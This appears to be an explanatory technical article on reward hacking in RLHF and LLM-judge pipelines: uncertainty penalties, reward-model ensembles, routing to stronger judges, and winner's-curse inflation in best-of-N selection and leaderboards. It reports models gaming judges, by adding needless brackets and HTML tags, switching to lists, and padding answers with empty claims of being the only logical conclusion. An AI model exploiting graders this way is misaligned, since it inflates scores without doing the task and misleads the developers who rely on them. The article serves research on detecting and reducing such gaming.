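People who work with an overconfident judge may learn to discount its verdicts, but a model trained on the judge's scores learns to exploit them, because an answer the judge overrates gets the same reward as a good one. Getting a high score through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task well is called reward hacking. One proposed remedy is for the judge to report how uncertain each score is, so that uncertain scores count for less in training.

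### How training amplifies a judge's errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit the reward model to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which answers with scores r₁ and r₂ satisfy

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The developers then train a language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. The optimal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

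The exponential can make a rare flaw common. As an invented example, suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain a phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and all answers otherwise deserve the same score. After training, the phrase appears in 17% of answers with β = 1 and in 80% with β = 0.5.

Training also pushes the model towards answers that the reward model judges inaccurately. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters and checked how often a smaller one ranked pairs of answers the same way. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the smaller model's training data covered the answers, and on 58.1% when it did not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Answers outside that data became more common as training went on.

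Language-model judges have the same weakness. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 judge graded a model's solutions to school mathematics problems during training. The model began to add needless brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test questions peaked early.

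### Ensembles and worst-case scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer, and their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results with ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members were too alike, because they all started from the same pretrained model. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues had more success with three ways of combining the scores:

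- mean aggregation, which takes the average;
- worst-case optimisation, which takes the lowest score;
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which takes the average minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

They found that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but their preference labels came from a model instead of people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. To test Gleave and Irving's suspicion, they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times to produce reward models. On familiar data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. Their scores differed much more on answers from a model trained with one of them, especially if the reward models came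 from different pretraining runs.

A larger reward model then scored the results of training. When training used a single reward model, the larger model's scores often fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked worse than the other rules for combining scores. When the ensembles were used only to rank finished answers, not for training, the plain average usually did about as well as any rule that penalised disagreement. Much of the benefit of an ensemble may therefore come from averaging, which does not use the reported uncertainty.

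Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one question does not change the result. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 12, the preference is the same. A method that takes the lowest score would still always use the first model's scores and ignore the second's. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulls the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero.

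### The pessimistic effective reward

Coste's three rules began as heuristics, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive them all from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They replace the single score r with a probability distribution p over the scores an answer might deserve, and ask which single number should enter the training objective.

To guard against hacking, they imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p, so a wild departure from the reported distribution is expensive. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

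r̃ = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β × KL(Q from p) ]

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting this back gives

r̃ = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

When β is very large, the adversary can barely move and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest possible score, which gives worst-case optimisation. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

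r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β).

Take β = 1 and two answers to the same question. Answer A has a score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and answer B has a score of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their effective rewards are

A: 2.0 − 1.0²/2 = 1.50
B: 1.6 − 0.3²/2 = 1.555

If A and B were equally likely at the start, training on the plain scores would make A about 1.5 times as likely as B. With the penalty, B becomes slightly more likely than A, but A is more likely again if β is above about 1.14. At β = 0.1, the effective rewards are −3.0 for A and 1.15 for B.

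The penalty is also uncertain. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. A's penalty of 0.50 would then have a standard uncertainty of about 0.35, much larger than B's lead of 0.055.

The normal formula can also be a poor approximation when a few reward models score an answer much lower than the rest. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1, for an average of 1.4.

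| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.40 (the average) | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 (the lowest score) | no lower limit |

At β = 1, the normal formula's result is too high because the formula ignores the skew in the scores. At β = 0.2, its result is far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, since five or ten scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution.

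The formula's minus sign comes from the decision to guard against hacking. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version in which the trainer averages e^(r/β) over the uncertain reward. The effective reward is then μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. The original formula spares developers from tuning λ only because Hahami and colleagues, for simplicity, limit the adversary with the same β that the training objective already uses to limit how far the model moves. A developer who lets the two values differ has to tune the penalty.

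The reported standard deviation must also match the real errors. If an ensemble reports half the true value, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Ordinary preference data make this harder, because a pair can get the same label whether 51% or 99% of people agree on it. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting probabilities instead of labels and training with a scoring rule that rewards calibration. The paper's main text contains no training runs, so evidence that such penalties work has to come from other experiments.

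### Switching the penalty on and off

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built a reward model that returns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The model learns both values from ordinary preference pairs. The difference between two answers' scores has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The model's predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over that distribution. A wider distribution pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the fit improves if the model widens the distribution on pairs it gets wrong and narrows it on pairs it gets right.

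They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately with each of several reward models. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows the highest win rate for each reward model and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward | Best step | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14.6% |
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average | 896 | 47.0% |
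| Five models, average minus variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Distributional model with uncertainty penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

Comparing the two rows for the average best isolates the effect of an uncertainty penalty, because both use the same five reward models. The penalty added 0.8 points, too little to mean much if each figure comes from one training run, as seems to be the case.

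Sun and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty on the distributional model. With no penalty, the model performed about as well as an ordinary reward model. A weight of 10 gave the result in the table, and with a weight of 50 the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. The penalty measures how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers, so it depends on the means as well as on σ. This makes the results weaker evidence for reporting uncertainty than they seem. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and all the other answers have the same mean, then at a weight of 10 an answer with that mean has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points. An answer whose mean is four points higher has an overlap of e^(−4²/8), or 0.14, and loses only 1.4, so its lead grows from 4 points to 12.6.

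The penalty therefore favours answers with extreme scores, when it should do the opposite if the extreme score came from an exploit. Penalising σ directly worked less well in the same experiment. Some of the improvement may come from stretching the reward scale in this way rather than from the uncertainty.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the score, without changing the reward. The model can therefore move freely only where the reward is reliable. In six of seven set-ups, a language-model judge rated the aesthetic value of a text from 1 to 100 and returned an interval, which was wider when it predicted that people would disagree. The variance was the interval's squared width divided by 12, as in a Type B evaluation. In the seventh set-up, the uncertainty came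 from ten reward models.

For each of the seven set-ups, they trained 80 models in the ordinary way and 80 with the variance-aware method. The average results were practically the same, but the variance-aware models differed less from each other and were less likely to end up worse than the starting model. That risk fell from 36% to 7% for Mistral-7B judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 29% to 5% for GPT-2 with the ten reward models. The smallest relative improvement was from 48% to 41%.

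A stronger pull towards the starting model could explain much of this. In the printed algorithm, the ordinary method has a penalty weight of 1. A judge's interval of 20 points has a variance of 33, so the variance-aware method would penalise moving away from the starting model 33 times as heavily for that answer. A fair control would apply the same average weight to every answer. Staying close to the starting model would also have given up little improvement. The reported risks and spreads imply that training raised the average score by only about 0.2 points in the Gemini 2.0 set-up with Mistral-7B.

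The six set-ups with a language-model judge could not reveal reward hacking either, because they treated the midpoint of the judge's interval as the true score. Only the GPT-2 set-up used a separate, larger reward model for the final check.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

An uncertain score can also be a reason to consult a more accurate judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a fast reward model that compares two answers and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, which is slower but more accurate.

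The estimate leaves out uncertainty when people would split evenly between two good answers, because a stronger judge could not settle those pairs.

They compared this rule with sending about the same number of pairs at random, which isolates the value of the uncertainty signal better than most experiments do. On RM-Bench, a set of pairs where style can mislead the judge, the fast model alone was right on 68.0% of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. On the easier RewardBench, sending 9% raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% for random pairs.

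The gains were smaller when the scores were used to train a language model. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. The table shows its win rate on Arena-Hard, which was 24.5% before training.

| Comparisons sent to the stronger judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
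| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Choosing by uncertainty did best in every row. But random routing twice did worse than no routing, although it replaced some of the fast model's scores with those of a better judge. Either these results vary by a point or two from run to run, or mixing the two kinds of score makes the results somewhat worse. The second explanation is plausible because the method discards DeepSeek-R1's uncertainty and treats its clear verdicts as almost certain. A 99% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(99), or about 4.6, which could outweigh several milder comparisons.

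Xu and colleagues measured general quality and did not test for hacking. None of the other experiments varied only the reported uncertainty and then had people check whether hacking fell. Researchers could test this by training several models on the same ensemble in three ways: on the average score, with each answer's own uncertainty penalty, and with the same penalties shuffled at random among the answers. The shuffled version would show how much of any benefit comes from simply having a penalty. The models trained in all three ways should end up equally far from the starting model, since a model that barely changes has little opportunity to hack.

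### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An uncertainty penalty works only if uncertain scores tend to be wrong and confident ones right. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, as an upper bound on the expected size of the reward error that rises with the uncertainty. The method reduced hacking by up to 93.6%, but it was tested in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with artificial annotators, where the assumption may hold more easily than for essays or chat.

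For an ensemble, one can write each member's score as

score = true value + shared error + member's own error

The spread between members depends only on the errors they don't share. Suppose all members overrate an answer by 2 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.045, so the answer stays overrated by 1.955 points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about judges in general, whose disagreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

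Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors after training. In their preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied much more of the source, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. Each time, every member of the ensemble favoured the change. Eisenstein and colleagues say ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers. But training moves a model's answers far from the ensemble's training data, where they say all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

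Sun and colleagues observed something similar without any training. The spread of a five-member ensemble was about the same on familiar chat data as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, so it was a poor indicator that material was new.

Dai and colleagues tested two ensembles of four reward models in training, one with a variance penalty and one that took the lowest score. Both still suffered from over-optimisation, as the gold model's score fell behind while the training reward rose. In their own method, the reward model also learns to predict the next word in its training data and gives the lowest possible value to any word outside the range it predicts, rather than relying on disagreement between models. The gold score then kept rising for reward models of all three sizes tested. Scores for familiar wording can still be wrong, however, as the 75.9% agreement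 on familiar answers shows.

A penalty also gives the model something new to exploit. In the example with β = 1, answer A gains half a point if its standard deviation falls from 1.0 to zero, the same as if its average score rose by half a point. The model may reduce the standard deviation by writing a clearer answer, or by finding a style that all the reward models happen to score highly.

### Cautious training before the reward model is used

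Developers can also introduce caution at an earlier stage. Many first train a model offline on a fixed set of preferences, with a coefficient β that keeps it close to its starting point, then let it generate new answers for a reward model to score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more cautious first stage leaves more room for hacking in the second, though one might expect it to leave less.

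Researchers trained Qwen3-14B offline at three levels of caution (β), then trained each version further on the average score of three small reward models. The true measure was accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure hacking, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which reward exceeded accuracy over the whole run. The totals were 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1.0 and 145.8 for β = 2.38, so measured hacking increased with caution. The disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

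The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three results fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so a rank correlation of three points cannot reach the reported significance below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The second stage's penalty for moving away from the starting point also increased with β, so the three versions differed in both stages.

The measure may have failed for the least cautious model. Its gap reached about −3 million, which is hard to interpret as a difference between a reward and an accuracy. The model probably solved none of the first batch of problems, so the formula divided by a constant of about 0.0000001. A later accuracy of 36% would then produce a gap of roughly that size. Because the total ignores negative gaps, this model would seem almost free of hacking however it behaved.

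The proposed explanation does not fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes answers less varied, which leaves the reward model vulnerable. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels. The proof in their appendix also implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support.

The experiment also did not use uncertainty to lower any reward. The models trained on the plain average, and the researchers only recorded the disagreement, so the experiment gives no reason to reject a penalty like μ − σ²/(2β). The possibility the experiment raises is still worth testing, because developers often assume that a cautious first stage makes the second one safer.

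### Probabilities in place of pass or fail

The simplest way for a pass/fail judge to report uncertainty to a training process is to supply its probability of a pass as the reward, but there is little reason to expect this to prevent reward hacking. If a judge passes an answer in 70% of repeated runs, the average reward is 0.7 whether the trainer gives 1 or 0 based on each verdict or gives 0.7 every time. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes this equivalence for rewards based on the probability of a known reference answer. Using the probability removes random noise from the reward, but training still optimizes for the same target, including any error in the judge.

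An error that affects a grader's verdict usually affects the probability it reports as well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tests a pass-or-fail checker that looks only at the last two digits of an answer. The checker gives the same reward to fully correct answers and to hacks that get only those digits right. A probability based on the same check would not distinguish them either.

Graded rewards can even prolong the hacking. Many training methods score a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average, and divide by its standard deviation. If all four answers in a group pass, pass-or-fail rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. If the judge instead gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the best answer gets a standardised reward of 1.2, nearly as much as the 1.5 it would get for being the only one of four to pass. The model is then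 trained on differences of one percentage point, which may reflect the judge's preferences more than the quality of the answers.

Graded rewards can also measure partial success. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes them for instructions with several requirements, where an answer may meet only some. If an answer meets seven out of ten requirements and gets a reward of 0.7, the judge may be quite sure of that score. A trainer who treats it as uncertainty would penalise the wrong thing.

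Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that a model can hack a graded reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems, using the model in training as the judge. They asked it "Is the answer correct?" about each solution and used the logarithm of its probability for "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with pass-or-fail rewards from the answer key.

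As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to add empty phrases asserting that it was the only logical conclusion. These phrases raised the judge's stated probability that the answer was correct without making it correct. The comparison with the answer key does not show whether using probabilities as rewards made this problem better or worse, because that would require a comparison with pass-or-fail verdicts from the same judge.

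Averaging the log-probabilities of four different judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Rentschler and Roberts got better results by inserting the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly at 1%. The result comes from one small model and from questions with a single numerical answer. To use this method for essays or conversations, a developer would first have to find sufficiently reliable reference labels.

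## Choosing the best of many graded answers or runs

Developers can also use a judge without training a model, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high even if nobody exploits the judge. The winner usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. Their true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the true quality of the top-scoring answer averages half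 its score, or 1.25.

Choosing the top answer is still worthwhile, because a random answer averages 0. Choosing with a perfect judge would give 1.77. Statisticians call the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision is not a bad one.

The inflation is largest when the candidates are close in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper that named the curse, give results for three options whose estimates each have an error of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If their true values are 1 apart, it is on average 0.54 too high, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it is on average 0.07 too high, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

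### Shrinking the winning score

If the judge's uncertainty is known, the developer can correct the score s by shrinking it towards the mean m of the candidates:

estimate = m + r(s − m), where r = σ²/(σ² + u²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality and u is the standard uncertainty of a score. In the example r is 0.5, so a score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, with a standard uncertainty of u√r, or 0.71. The formula does not include the number of candidates, so if m, σ and u are right and the errors are independent, a score of 2.50 implies the same expected quality whether the answer was chosen over two others or over 200.

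In practice the developer has to estimate these values. Subtracting u² from the variance of the scores gives σ², but 16 scores are too few to estimate that variance well. If the estimate is off by one standard error, r could come out anywhere from 0.21 to 0.63, so it is better to pool the scores from many questions. The developer also has to measure u against reference labels, not from repeated runs.

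*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) evaluated shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models test four new versions at a time and keep the best one if it beats the current version. When they used 16 test items to choose the winner, its measured advantage over the average candidate was about 5 points too large. Shrinkage reduced the average error to 0.6 points, although the estimate of r from any single run was imprecise.

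Shrinkage changes the estimated quality of the answers, but it can change which answer is chosen only when some scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose the judge grades eight of the 16 answers with an uncertainty of 0.5, perhaps because it can check them against a source, and the other eight with an uncertainty of 2. The top raw score would be one of the more uncertain scores about 86% of the time. It would average 3.3, but the true quality of the answer that received it would average only 0.8.

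Shrinkage multiplies the well-graded scores by 0.8 and the poorly graded ones by 0.2. Choosing the highest shrunk score raises the average true quality from 0.8 to 1.3. A developer who has only the scores, without their uncertainties, cannot do this. Unlike the variance penalties used in training, shrinkage raises uncertain scores that are below the mean as well as lowering those above it.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices

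In the first example, choosing by score achieves 1.25/1.77, or 71%, of the gain a perfect judge would give. Under the same assumptions, this share equals the correlation between score and true quality among answers to the same question. Developers often report the correlation across all questions instead, which can be much higher. Giving higher scores on easy questions, where most answers are good, raises that correlation but doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question.

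*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but the correlation within a prompt was 0.27, and choosing by score captured only 21% of the possible gain. Coarse scores were part of the problem, since 67% of the pairs of answers were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%.

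### Judges that share errors

Averaging several judges reduces u, but by less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. If J judges each have an error variance of σₑ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

v = σₑ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Dividing σₑ² by v gives the effective number of judges, J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

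In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

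The next table applies this correlation to the 16 answers. Each judge alone has an error of 1, as before.

| Judges averaged | Best score, independent errors | True quality behind it | Best score, correlation 0.39 | True quality behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 2.19 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 2.13 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.08 | 1.50 |

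When the judges' errors are correlated, going from four judges to nine adds only 0.04 to the quality of the chosen answer. Only errors that differ between answers affect the choice. If every judge scores every answer to a question two points too high, the choice stays the same.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a guarantee for a search over K answers that doesn't depend on how their true quality is distributed. If the tails of the judges' mean error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score is on average too high by at most

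√(2v · ln K)

plus any error common to all answers to the question. The average loss in quality, compared with the best answer among the K, is at most twice that amount. The bound grows slowly, and going from 16 answers to 256 raises it by only 41%. But it is also loose. For 16 answers and one judge, it allows an inflation of 2.35 and a loss of 4.71, while the actual averages in the example are 1.25 and 0.52.

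When a search adapts to earlier scores, the guarantee holds only if the judges' errors stay within the same limits on the new answers. A model that learns what the judges score highly could easily break this condition.

Estimating v is harder than computing the bound, because the judges' disagreement doesn't reveal errors they share. Mistakes in the reference also enter every judge's measured error and look like a shared error. Kohli's correlation may be somewhat too high for this reason, since 100 people can be almost evenly split. The ensemble paper proposes measuring the errors against two references whose own mistakes are unrelated. Multiplying the two sets of measured errors and averaging the products cancels out those mistakes.

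In a test on school mathematics, this method produced a valid but useless guarantee. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61 because there were only 80 pairs of answers. An informative guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

More judges did help a little in the same paper. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions, and choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions. Single judges did 2.8 points worse on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five scores clearly beat the plain average. Only about 3% of the model's answers were correct, which made the search unusually hard, but 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer.

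### Publishing the best of many variants

The same inflation affects benchmarks when a developer tests many versions of a model, or many ways of grading it, and publishes the best result. Messing simulated this using the variance components from his ratings of political ideology. In the simulation, reporting the best of 10 configurations raised the score by an average of 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale, without any improvement in the model.

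The expected gain is the pipeline's standard deviation times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. In standard tables, that maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.00 for 27. Trying 27 configurations would inflate the score by about 0.34 points, which is 30% more than the inflation from trying 10. Messing gives 1.95 for the maximum of 27 draws and "roughly 40%" for the increase, both slightly off.

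Averaging over more judges and prompts leaves less noise to exploit:

| Grading design | Reduction in the inflation from 10 tries |
|---|---|
| 1 judge, 8 prompts | 12% |
| 3 judges, 1 prompt | 30% |
| 3 judges, 5 prompts | 46% |

Judges matter more than prompts because differences in their overall leniency make up 73% of the exploitable variance. A developer can exploit leniency only by choosing the judge, which limits what the simulation shows. If the benchmark prescribes one judge for everyone, that judge's leniency raises all variants' scores equally, and the inflation from 10 tries would be at most about 0.14 points. Prescribing the judge is therefore an easy defence against this kind of selection, although the score still depends on which judge the benchmark prescribes.

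The best-documented case of testing many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, where the votes come from people rather than AI judges. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for vision models. Messing writes that Meta published only the highest-scoring variant, but Singh and colleagues could not show this directly because they did not have the private scores.

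They did test how much luck could contribute by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from that noise. The intervals of about ±20 points imply a standard uncertainty of about 10, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

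More votes reduce this gain. Arena estimates an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, far below the gains of 50 points or more that Singh and colleagues simulated. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that their simulation mixes the effect of lucky votes with real differences between variants, which a benchmark is meant to find. Only the part of the winner's lead that comes from lucky votes is inflation. The distinction is sound, but a reader who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much of it comes from luck.

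Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Collecting fresh votes removes the inflation from picking the best-scoring variant only if the earlier votes no longer count. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 fresh ones, about 60% of the inflation would remain. The policy does not require publishing how many variants a developer tried.

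### Leaderboards and repeated selection

A leaderboard's top score is inflated even if every developer submits only one model, because the winner is selected for its high score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of the benchmark's tasks and ranking all the models on it. Each time, they compare the winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on the full benchmark. They then scale down the average excess to account for the full benchmark having more tasks.

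On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models both solved 79.2%. The method lowers this to 78.3%, a correction of 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. The method also puts 13 models in a leading group that cannot be ranked reliably from the benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

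Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. However, redrawing tasks cannot reveal a judge's consistent preference for one model's style.

Scores can become increasingly inflated when a developer repeatedly selects versions using the same items. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final version's score on the selection items exceeded its accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. More cautious rules for accepting a new version did not lead to better final versions than keeping whichever version scored higher. This fits Gelman's point that the winner's curse distorts the estimate more reliably than it harms the choice.

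### What a report of a selected score should disclose

The surest correction is to grade the winner again on items that weren't used to select it. Hu and Tang found that 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. New items are not enough if the same judge grades them, because a variant that won because of that judge's errors will benefit from them again. The second grading should use people or a judge with different errors. When a single answer is chosen from 16, there are no new items to grade, so only a different grader can help.

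Whether or not there is a second grading, a report of a selected score should include:

- the number of candidates tried, counting withdrawn variants and alternative judges or prompts;
- the rule for choosing among them;
- the mean and standard deviation of all their scores;
- the standard uncertainty of each score, leaving out errors that affect all candidates equally.

Singh and colleagues go further and recommend that leaderboards publish the score of every submitted variant, with no option to withdraw it, and limit how many a developer may test at once. Developers may not want to reveal unreleased models, but a mean and a standard deviation reveal little about any one of them. With invented numbers, a report could read:

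> The released model scored 73.6%, the highest of 27 variants tested. The variants' scores averaged 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and each score has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. Shrinking the released model's score towards the average gives an estimate of 71.1% (95% interval 69.5% to 72.7%).

This interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the mean and spread of the variants as known. If the developer disclosed only the number of variants and the uncertainty of 1.5 points, a reader could still calculate that selection inflates the score by at most 2.0 × 1.5, or 3 points, on average. The number of variants alone isn't enough, since the best of 27 precise scores can be more trustworthy than the better of two noisy ones.
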